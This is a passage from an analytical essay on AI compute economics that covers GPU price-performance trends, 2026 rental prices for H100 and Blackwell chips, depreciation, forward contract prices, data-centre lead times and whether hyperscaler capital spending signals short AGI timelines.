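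From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance improved by only about 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and the similar H200. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Buyers then moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and price-performance began to double roughly every year. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, bought 2.3 times as much performance as one spent on an H100.

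How much buyers gained by waiting depended on when they started. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, a typical buyer who waited from spring 2023 to spring 2024 got about 13% more compute for the same money, while one who waited from spring 2024 to spring 2025 got about 100% more.

Epoch AI's estimate uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, and a real job may run much slower. It includes the price of the chip but not the rest of the server, the network or the building. The series uses a single price for most chips, so it misses later discounts and price rises. It stops at the end of 2025, so it does not show whether the 2026 shortage raised the price of new chips.

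Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, while its price for the H100 includes Nvidia's profit. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as one spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought 4.4 times as much. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, which these figures leave out.

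*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, from the mid-2000s to 2025, but only Nvidia's chips. In its data, the speed of 16-bit calculations doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled about every five years. Together, those trends imply that speed per dollar grew by about 41% a year, which is within Epoch AI's range.

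Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from memory) improved much more slowly, doubling only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because prices also rose, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 7% a year. Bandwidth limits the speed of some jobs, often including producing text with a large model, because the chip has to wait for data. A company that buys chips for such jobs may gain much less from waiting than it would expect from the 49% figure.

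### What happened to rental prices

Dylan Patel gave $2 an hour as a typical price for an H100 in 2024. Ornn, a computing-power trading platform that publishes price indexes, put the price at $2.69 in early August 2026 and $3.28 a month later. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported Ornn's prices in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* and attributed the rise to a shortage of newer chips. At the time, an H200, which has more memory than an H100, cost $4.56 an hour, and a Blackwell B200 cost $6.75. The H100's price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days, so the size of one month's rise means little.

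Every chip in Ornn's series cost more to rent in October than in January, including the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. In *Charts of the Week*, Sternstein (2026) found that these prices were 9% to 143% above a straight line falling to zero over six years. Sternstein writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has an interest in showing that chips keep their value.

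In the same comparison, A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below the line than above it, so for much of the chips' lives rents had fallen faster than a six-year decline would imply. Prices began to rise sharply only in April 2026. A company that waited to rent an H100 probably saved money before then and lost money afterwards.

Comparing prices across different indexes can be misleading. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of hourly H100 rental prices from mid-October. One was $2.74, based on completed rentals at neoclouds, with more weight given to large rentals. The other was $3.53, the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers.

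Some gap between these measures is normal. An advertised price counts even if nobody pays it, and large customers can often negotiate a discount. The median also counts a small provider with a high price as much as a large one with a low price.

Only repeated readings from the same index can reliably show whether rents have changed. The second index's $2.74 in October was 16% below Ornn's $3.28 in September, but the second index had risen by 4.6% over the previous 30 days.

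| Date | H100 price per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.00 | Patel's typical market price |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn index |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals at neoclouds |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| Late November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price |

The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which also gives prices of $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. Prices for newer chips had risen much more than the H100's. Silicon Data, another company that tracks rents, found that the spot price of a B200, for immediate rental without a long contract, rose 28% between May and November. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported that prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month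 contracts over the same period. A company that waited from May to November to rent a B200 therefore paid more on any of these terms.

### Why older chips became more valuable

Patel had calculated that if new chips were plentiful, competition from them would cut an H100's rent to about $1 an hour in 2026. In late November, the rent was nearly three times that.

During a shortage, the rent should instead depend on what customers can earn with a chip, as he had argued, and specifically on what the least profitable customer who still rents one can earn. If 150 customers each want one of 100 chips, the rent must rise until 50 drop out, so it settles near what a chip is worth to the least profitable of the remaining 100. More profitable customers pay the same rent and keep the rest of what they earn.

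In a later 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said compute cost $10 to $15 million per megawatt per year and that the price had started to rise. Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. He added that almost anyone could rent recent Nvidia chips, run a freely available model on them and earn more than they paid in rent. As long as that is true, more customers will want chips, and rents should keep rising.

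Patel thought that the leading labs might have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt if they wanted 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Each calculation would not necessarily cost more, because the newest chips, according to Patel, do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If the price per megawatt doubled and each watt did three times as much work, the cost of a calculation would fall by a third. Owners of old chips would gain from the price rise only if the shortage was bad enough for customers to pay more for older hardware too.

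Better software is another reason old chips can earn more. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the cost of producing text on different chips at the rents of September 1, 2026. On the A100, an older chip, a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $0.28 with Llama-2-70B, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. They cost $0.12 with gpt-oss-120b, a newer model that uses about 5 billion. These figures assume the chip is always busy. For the same rent, the A100 produced more than twice as much text with the newer model.

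On an H100, the cost hardly changed, from $0.26 to $0.27, so the A100 was cheaper for the newer model. But a model that uses so few parameters should also be cheaper to run on an H100, and Ornn's figures combine tests that different groups ran with different software. Ornn also estimated the A100's result for the older model. It is plausible from this comparison that new models can make old chips competitive again, but the comparison is poor evidence for the exact size of the effect.

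The price of tokens also fell in autumn 2026, but demand grew enough to make up for it. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48% while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is consistent with customers responding to cheaper AI by using much more of it, although new models and new uses also added to demand.

The shortage also lets owners of new chips keep much of the benefit of better hardware, so companies that waited to rent those chips got only part of the saving. At the September rents, generating text with gpt-oss-120b cost 44% less on a B200 than on an H100. By late November the B200's rent had risen by about 40% while the H100's had changed little, which would cut the B200's cost advantage to perhaps 10 to 30%.

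### How many years a chip keeps earning

An early buyer's loss depends partly on how long the chip stays useful. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of overestimating how long their chips would last. A company that pays $30,000 for a chip records $5,000 a year in depreciation if it expects to use the chip for six years, or $10,000 a year if it expects three. Assuming a longer life therefore makes early profits look higher. Burry estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

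Burry thought a chip's life was three years or less, and some sceptics argue for two. Hyperscalers generally assume five or six. The hardware trend partly supports Burry. If an old chip is worth only what it would cost to buy the same performance new, a chip bought for $100 is worth $30 after three years and $9 after six.

The depreciation period does not change how much a chip earns. A hyperscaler that shortened it from six years to three would report lower profits at first, but it would have spent the same cash and own the same chips. Lenders have more reason to choose the period carefully because they can lose money. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's lenders also spread the cost of its GPUs evenly over six years, with no value left at the end. But long customer contracts protect those lenders, so their willingness to use six years may depend as much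 on the contracts as on the chips.

Few chips wear out in three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts their physical life at seven to nine years. Google's cloud planned to stop renting out its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's cloud had retired the V100 after eight years, though in both cases the chips still worked.

The most commonly quoted failure rate for the H100, 9% a year, comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 chips, where faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted work 220 times in 54 days. But that count includes interruptions that a restart could fix. Staff at a University of Illinois computing centre replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on two replacements among 608 chips, so it could be quite inaccurate.

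These rates suggest that the yearly failure rates of 10% and 30% considered earlier for the $100 chip were too high. Old chips are far more likely to become unprofitable than to fail. If 1% of chips fail each year, the break-even first-year value rises by less than a dollar.

Contracts are better evidence of whether customers will keep paying. In August 2026 CoreWeave said it had signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after Nvidia introduced them. The chips may be younger than that, since one CoreWeave bought in 2022 would be seven years old by then. The contract shows that a customer expects to have work for A100s until 2029, but a chip can stay in use for a long time at a low price.

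CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, also said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. If the rent had followed the hardware trend, it would have fallen to 67% after one year and 45% after two. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, replied to Burry that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used, but that doesn't show how much rent they earn. Both executives want investors to believe that chips last.

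Renewals matter because second-hand sales provide little evidence of what these chips are worth. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's loan agreements forbid it from selling the GPU servers. The first contract reflects what a customer expected when the chip was new, while the renewal shows what the chip is worth once better ones exist. At renewal, the owner will accept almost any rent that beats leaving the machine switched off, and the customer will pay no more than it would cost to provide the same compute itself.

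Cape Fear Advisors warned that a renewal may be a poor guide if the two companies do other business together. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and a customer that large may accept a price for reasons unrelated to one batch of chips.

Rental prices so far support the six-year life, but most of this evidence comes from a period of shortage, when Burry's argument is weakest. If chips become plentiful, six years could still prove too long for chips bought in 2025 and 2026.

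### The break-even value at actual prices

Actual rents can be used to check the earlier example's assumption of $30 for ordinary use value. Patel puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour. The chip's $30,000 price accounts for about $0.68 of that, and the other $0.72 covers everything else, such as the building, network and electricity. A chip rented out all year at $2 an hour would then earn about $11,200 after those other costs, or $37 for every $100 of its purchase price.

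If the rent had fallen to $1, as it should have with plentiful supply, the chip would earn only $8 per $100. At $2.95 it would earn $65, or $48 if it sat idle a fifth of the time. These figures are rough because the other costs vary between data centres, but the difference between $8 and $65 is large enough to determine when to buy.

The table shows how the break-even first-year value changes with the price of computing power, still assuming a 10% interest rate and that a chip earns $150 in the year AGI arrives. The last two columns give the yearly chance of AGI arriving that is needed to justify buying now.

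| Change over the coming year | Break-even first-year value | Chance needed if ordinary use earns $30 | Chance needed if ordinary use earns $37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance doubles | $55 | 20% | 16% |
| Price-performance grows 66% | $45 | 13% | 7% |
| Price-performance grows 49% | $39 | 7.5% | 2% |
| Price-performance grows 36% | $33 | 3% | None |
| Price-performance grows 6% | $14 | None | None |
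| Computing power costs the same | $9 | None | None |
| Computing power costs 10% more | $0 | None | None |
| Computing power costs 20% more | −$9 | None | None |

Epoch AI's 49% is also slightly too high for this formula because it is adjusted for inflation, while the interest rate is not. Without the adjustment, price-performance grew 45% a year, which gives a break-even value of $37. At a rent of $2, a company with no view about AGI would have been almost indifferent between buying and waiting.

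Actual price changes made the decision less close. Price-performance grew slowly after early 2023, so buying then was better as long as the chip earned more than $14 in its first year. In spring 2024, price-performance was about to double. If its chips earned $37, a company that bought then ended up about $18 per $100 worse off than one that waited a year. A company with a three-year median for AGI could still have defended the purchase beforehand, since its 21% yearly chance of AGI was above the required 16%, but AGI did not arrive that year.

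At late-2026 rents, buying now is better in every row of the table, because a chip earns $65 in its first year, which is more than the break-even value even if price-performance doubles. This holds whether timelines are short or long, as long as the company expects rents to stay high for a year and can get the chip at a price close to Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

That last condition may not hold. If Nvidia doubled the price of a chip while rents and the buyer's other costs stayed the same, the same earnings would be only about $33 per $100 spent. Buying would then make sense only if the price of computing power was unlikely to fall much or AGI might arrive soon. A shortage helps a buyer most when rents have risen but new chip prices have not yet caught up.

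### What forward prices imply

The price of a long rental contract gives some idea of what people expect rents to be later. Ornn publishes estimated prices for contracts of one month to five years. By its estimates, a one-year contract for a B200 costs 98% as much per hour as a one-month contract, and a three-year contract costs 69% as much. For the three-year average to be so much lower, the rent in the second and third years must average

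(3 × 69.1 − 97.9) / 2 ≈ 55%

of the one-month price. The same calculation gives the figures for the other chips and years.

| Chip | First year | Second and third years | Fourth and fifth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 86% | 59% | 47% |
| H200 | 80% | 36% | 33% |
| B200 | 98% | 55% | 31% |
| B300 | 81% | 51% | 43% |

The B200 estimates imply that its rent will hardly change for a year and then fall sharply, reaching about 31% of the one-month price by the fourth and fifth years. That is a fall of roughly 25% a year. If rents followed the 49% hardware trend, they would be at about 20% after four years. Ornn's analysts therefore seem to expect the shortage to ease but older chips to keep more of their value than the trend implies.

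The A100's rent falls least, even though Nvidia announced the chip more than six years ago. This may be partly because it has already lost most of its original value. Demand for it was also strong in 2026. Customers were renting 74% of available A100s in March and 90% in September, even though providers offered 13% more of them.

Ornn's figures are analysts' estimates, and nobody has promised to trade at them. Long contracts also cost less per hour because the customer gives up the option to leave early, so the table may exaggerate how far people expect rents to fall. Ornn published most of the estimates in mid-August, before the autumn's price rises.

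Silicon Data's more recent prices support the same conclusion. Between May and November, the price of a 24-month B200 contract rose 14%, half as much as the spot price, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22%. If the two contracts had cost the same per hour in May, these increases would imply that the expected rent for the second year rose by only about 6%. Customers and suppliers evidently thought that much of the increase in rents would not last.

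A public futures market would provide better evidence. In August, the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from October 5, subject to regulators' approval (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). These contracts would let a cloud company fix the rent it will receive, or a lab the rent it will pay, in advance.

Even futures prices for compute would need careful reading. An oil trader can buy oil today, store it and sell it next year, so the futures price for next year cannot rise far above today's price plus the cost of storage. But an unused GPU hour is lost, as 杨 pointed out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The futures price of a GPU hour in 2028 is therefore not closely tied to today's price, and depends on what traders expect and how much they will pay to avoid risk.

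### How new supply could lower rents

By late November the shortage showed signs of easing. SpaceX cut the rent on small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current market price. Parekh attributed these details to a report by SemiAnalysis, which saw signs of a wider cooling in prices.

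The $5 offer is useful evidence because it is a real price for compute in the near future. It implies a faster fall in prices than Ornn's estimates, which put the H200's average rent over the next year at 80% of the one-month price. But a company that suddenly has 50,000 chips to rent out may offer an unusually low price to find customers for them.

Other prices moved in both directions. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and its H200 and B200 indexes had fallen 16% and about 9% since early November. But the implied rents EconoTimes reported rose 15% for the H200 and 5% for the B200 in the week to November 28. Elon Musk replied that only groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some large, tightly connected clusters cost more and SpaceX's average price was rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk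 has an obvious interest in high rents, but large clusters can do training work that scattered chips cannot, so prices for large and small groups of chips could well diverge.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. One possible cause is the new US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, since suppliers may send those chips to American customers instead. If so, supply would increase only once, and rents might not keep falling.

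The increase in production could have a more lasting effect. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Nvidia also expects to sell its next generation, Rubin, in large numbers that year. If enough new chips are available, older ones would again have to compete with them on cost. Patel calculates that an H100 would then rent for about $0.70 an hour in 2027, less than a quarter of its November rent. That would no longer cover the other costs of running an H100 in a newly built data centre.

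Demand could also weaken. Patel noted that regulation might stop labs from releasing their best models, or that labs might hold them back for safety reasons. Either would slow the growth of their revenue per megawatt, and they could not outbid everyone else for compute. But he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50% of the compute added in 2027, so a large share of the new supply already has buyers.

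If Ornn's estimates are roughly right, a B200 will be most profitable over the coming year, while its rent is still close to today's. A company that can get the chip running within weeks will earn most of that rent, while a company that orders now and waits two years for delivery will receive it after the rent has fallen by about half.

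## Whether capacity can be had at short notice

The wait for new capacity depends mainly on how much the buyer wants. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead times a lab would face at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | What has to happen first | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | The lab rents GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | The lab buys GPUs | About 6 months |
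| About $3 billion | Someone builds a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Someone builds a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | A chip maker greatly expands an existing plant | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A chip maker builds a new plant | 4 to 5 years |

A lab can rent chips that are already installed, but if it buys tens of thousands of chips, it has to negotiate the order and wait for delivery. This took Meta six months when it added 10,000 A100s to a cluster. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new building, and a site of more than a gigawatt may need its own power plant.

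The largest orders exceed what existing chip plants can spare. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them, and the plant then has to install them. A new plant takes about three years to build, and permits can add to that. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of delay, though it thought a much shorter delay was plausible.

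Some companies have built data centres unusually quickly. xAI got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days, but it started with an empty appliance factory, and few buyers can find a suitable building with power nearby.

Small buyers have sometimes done much worse. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis had asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken all the capacity. Epoch AI's estimates treat each order separately, but when total orders exceed what the chip plants can make, even a customer who wants a few hundred chips may have to wait.

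### One large order from chip plant to data centre

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 that it wants a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Dylan Patel estimated that the chips would cost roughly $50 billion and require about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which plants make chips) of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 of memory.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of its 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC cannot add much more capacity until it has more clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines. According to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC's second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and an extra plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter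 in 2027 than in 2026 and says it has allowed for customers' finances and access to electricity, according to 박's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026).

The company in the example would depend on the capacity Nvidia had reserved at TSMC rather than deal with TSMC itself. Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. By November 2026, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than four times its quarterly revenue, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

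According to Patel's reconstruction, Google ordered too late to get many more chips for 2026, though it had plenty of money. It asked TSMC for them after use of its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, but TSMC had only enough spare capacity to offer 5 to 10% more.

Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK hynix, a Korean company and one of the main suppliers, said in October 2026 that its memory was effectively sold out through 2029, according to 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026). That included deals it was still negotiating, and signed contracts covered only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

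SK hynix also said customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). This may overstate the shortage, because a customer that expects to get half its order has a reason to ask for double, though the contracts require deposits, which make over-ordering more expensive. Samsung, its main rival, has sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2027 and expects the memory shortage to continue in 2028, according to 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026). Patel explained that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building plants, which take two years to complete.

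Other firms then join the processor and memory on a substrate, a small board that connects them to the rest of the server. Chiam and colleagues thought this packaging stage was becoming less of a problem, but adding packaging capacity still takes time. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would more than triple the capacity it reserves for Nvidia (NVIDIA, 2026). Production should start in the second half of 2027, but Kinsus expects to have all the extra capacity only in the third quarter of 2028.

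The building may be ready sooner than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, counting projected dates for unfinished sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that by November 2026 the largest were going from empty land to operation in under two years. Patel said Amazon had built data centres in as little as eight months.

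Electricity can take longer to secure. In July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for gas turbines to be delivered in 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). But a buyer can use ship engines, smaller turbines, fuel cells or batteries instead. Patel calculated that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour. A late buyer can therefore usually get power by paying extra, but has no good substitute for the newest chips.

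Finally, technicians have to install everything. Epoch AI generally assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Patel said that some cloud companies take six months to get new GPUs running, and that technicians have to remove or reconnect about 15% of Blackwell chips.

The table shows when the company might have to act for its data centre to open in December 2028. It assumes 18 months for construction, 18 months' notice for wafers and memory, six months for chip delivery and five months for installation.

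| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The company secures land and electricity | December 2026 |
| Builders start work | January 2027 |
| The chip supplier reserves wafers and memory | January 2027 |
| The company orders a particular chip | January 2028 |
| The chips arrive | July 2028 |
| The data centre opens | December 2028 |

The 18 months for wafers roughly matches the forecast in Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* for TSMC's newer 2-nanometre chips. The company can put off choosing its chips for a year after committing to almost everything else. But it can then choose only chips for which a supplier has already reserved wafers, and the building's power and cooling may rule out some of those.

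### What companies paid for in 2026

Capital spending in one year partly pays for capacity that opens much later. In a March 2026 interview, Patel discussed a forecast that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would spend a combined $600 billion that year. He said that a big part of Google's share, about $180 billion, went on deposits for turbines needed in 2028 and 2029, and other parts on data centre construction for 2027 and down payments on electricity. Companies had likewise paid in 2025 for some of the capacity that opened in 2026.

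A company that starts looking for a site in 2028 will therefore find much of the equipment already reserved. It may still be able to buy someone else's place in the queue. Patel described investors who foresaw the power shortage, bought up turbine orders between 2023 and 2025, and now charge more for them.

Epoch AI had expected long lead times to slow the growth of compute, because it assumed investors would wait to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next. It estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. So far companies have avoided much of that delay by paying for later stages before they know how earlier ones will turn out. Under Epoch AI's trend, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but in his later 2026 interview, Patel expected it to grow from 2 gigawatts to more than 5 during 2026.

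### Reserving a site first and buying chips later

A company can commit early to the slow parts of a data centre and leave the chips until later, as Anthropic and Meta do. The saving depends on how the total cost is split between the chips and the rest. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. At that ratio, every $100 of computing hardware needs a site that costs about $47.

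Suppose the company wants this capacity in two years and, as in the earlier examples, price-performance grows 49% a year and the interest rate is 10%. The table compares the cost of three plans in today's money, assuming the site's price does not change.

| Plan | Site | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the site and the chips now | $47 | $100 | $147 |
| Buy the site now and the chips in 18 months | $47 | $48 | $95 |
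| Buy both in 18 months | $41 | $48 | $88 |

The last plan is the cheapest, but it works only if a finished site is available at short notice. Buying the site now and the chips later gets about 90% of that plan's saving and has the building ready on time. If the company has to fix the chip price six months before delivery, the total rises to about $105 and it still gets about 70% of the saving. These figures use the growth rate for chips for all of the hardware, but cables and network equipment improve more slowly, so the real saving is probably somewhat smaller.

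The company also has less to lose if it changes its mind. After 18 months it will have spent $47 instead of $147, and another company may want the site. The main risk is that it will have a building and no chips. It can reduce this risk by paying a deposit to reserve part of a supplier's output, and it loses only the deposit if it cancels.

권 and 박 reported that SK hynix is building the shells of new plants earlier than planned, but will open the clean rooms in stages and add equipment only as demand requires. This protects SK hynix if demand falls, but a customer that orders late cannot count on the plant being ready to supply it.

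Exit clauses can also limit a commitment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company will no longer want its $47 site in a year, and that it could then recover only half the cost. Its expected loss is about $7. A clause that let it leave for a $10 fee would reduce the expected loss to $3, so the company should be willing to pay up to $4 for it. A supplier that has borrowed against the rent may refuse, or it may want the same right to leave, as SpaceX did with Anthropic.

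An option to extend a lease can serve a similar purpose. Epoch AI reported that the data centre company Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic's chips, with two options to extend it by five years each. Fluidstack can therefore keep the building for up to 20 years but has committed to only ten.

A buyer can pay in stages and still be committed to the full purchase. The lenders behind Anthropic's lease of Google's TPUs are releasing their money in about 16 stages, over a little more than a year, as the machines arrive. This protects the lenders from ever lending far more than the delivered equipment is worth, but Anthropic has still committed to the whole lease.

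### Small buyers and buyers that need half the supply

A start-up that wants 1,000 chips needs less than 0.01% of the AI chips that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026, so nobody has to build a factory to supply it. It can take over chips when another customer's contract ends, use an older model or pay more per hour. Dwarkesh Patel argued that Nvidia supplies many small clouds so that no single customer controls all the compute, which gives small renters more places to look. This doesn't always work, as the neoclouds had no chips available for SemiAnalysis in March 2026, but small groups of chips had become easier to find by November. A small buyer that waits therefore mainly risks a higher price and a delay of some months.

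OpenAI and Anthropic cannot get the capacity they want at short notice. In the later interview, Dylan Patel estimated that the two labs were together taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026. He forecast that they would be taking half of new compute by the end of 2027, largely because of contracts they had already signed. He counts Anthropic's models running on Amazon's cloud as part of Anthropic's share, so the labs would not directly rent all of this capacity.

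Patel expected the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and at most about 70 or 80 in 2028. If the labs took half of the 2027 total, their yearly additions would rise from 9 gigawatts to 25, and everyone else's would still rise from 21 to 25. But if the labs took 75% of 70 gigawatts in 2028, everyone else's would fall below 18. The labs would have to outbid customers who had expected to keep growing, and Patel doubted that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them that much.

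Large buyers also influence how much their suppliers build. Patel said chip and equipment makers remember past busts and expand less than the labs want. ASML could make about 70 of its most advanced machines in 2026, and he expected only about 100 a year by 2030. Each additional gigawatt of chips a year requires about three and a half of these machines. If a lab that wants a quarter of world supply delays its order, its suppliers may not build the plants it will need. A start-up's delay doesn't have this effect, because suppliers will still build the plants for other customers.

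A large buyer therefore has to order early, and it can use its size to get better treatment by paying deposits, signing five-year contracts and helping suppliers finance new plants. Chiam and colleagues described TSMC as a "kingmaker", since its decisions about who gets wafers determine which companies can grow. Suppliers may serve their largest customers before a smaller company that expects AGI just as soon.

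### What a two-year lead time means for short and long timelines

A company that orders a data centre with a two-year lead time in December 2026 cannot use it before December 2028. Its order should therefore depend on what it expects in 2029 and later. If it thinks AGI will probably arrive in 2027, it needs to rent or buy capacity that already exists.

The table shows the chance that AGI arrives before the data centre opens, assuming the same chance of AGI every year.

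| When the company orders | When the data centre opens | With a three-year median | With a ten-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2028 | 37% | 13% |
| December 2027 | December 2029 | 50% | 19% |
| December 2028 | December 2030 | 60% | 24% |

A year's delay adds 13 percentage points to the chance of being too late if the median AGI timeline is three years, but only about 6 if it is ten.

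But delaying the site saves so little that even a company with long timelines may do better to start now. Putting off the $47 site for a year saves about $4 in interest but leaves the company with no capacity in the third year from now. Suppose chips for that year would just cover their cost without AGI but earn $150 with it. Having them when AGI arrives would then be worth about $106 in today's money, after subtracting the cost of owning them. The company should secure the site now if the chance of AGI arriving in that year is above about 4%. That chance is 13% with a three-year median and 6% with a ten-year median.

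This assumes the company can get enough chips to fill the building when it opens. If chips are still scarce in 2028, a company with no reservation may miss the third year despite having paid for the site. A company with short timelines should therefore reserve some chips as well as the building, even if it gives up part of the saving from waiting.

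## Whether early buying shows a belief in short timelines

A company that orders a data centre today for 2029 must have some view of what compute will be worth then. Some writers go further and treat spending in 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the buyers expect AGI within a few years.

### The inference from spending to beliefs

Buying hardware before it is needed normally wastes money because hardware improves so quickly. In the chip example, a company that buys a $100 chip a year early and leaves it idle loses $39. A company that accepts this loss on billions of dollars' worth of chips presumably expects something to make them far more valuable before better ones arrive, and AGI is the obvious candidate. The company's spending also seems to be better evidence of its beliefs than its executives' forecasts, because it would lose far more money on an unneeded data centre than they would on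 a wrong forecast.

The spending is large enough to strain the buyers' finances. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow over twelve months had fallen by 70%, to $62 billion.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture capitalist David Cahn argued that only AGI could justify the data centres companies were then proposing. He imagined inferring a probability of AGI from their total spending, and thought that probability was rising while scientists' own estimates fell. He named Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave as the companies going "all in", whereas Microsoft and Amazon seemed to him more interested in getting customers to adopt existing AI. *When Will We Make God?* makes the same inference about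 hyperscalers in general, arguing that they would not invest so much if they thought AGI was 10, 20 or 30 years away.

Revenue growth since Cahn wrote has badly weakened his premise. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then a little over $5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $68 billion, from customers paying for AI that already existed. That doesn't justify every planned data centre, but it shows that spending that looks absurd against this year's revenue can look reasonable a year later.

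Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, turned the inference into an economic model. They put the capital spending of five companies (the four above and Oracle) at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $1.1 trillion expected in 2027. Assuming that companies invest until a further dollar would earn no extra profit, they calculated that AI must become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the 2027 figure.

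On its own, that increase would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. Economists would consider that a big effect, but it is much smaller than one would expect from AI that can do most human work. The paper's more dramatic scenarios come from further jumps in productivity, and the Wachters chose the 50% yearly probability of those jumps to fit industry forecasts, not spending.

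Their equations also show why total spending reveals so little about timelines. In the simplest version, which leaves out the cost of expanding quickly, the capital that AI companies want grows by a factor of

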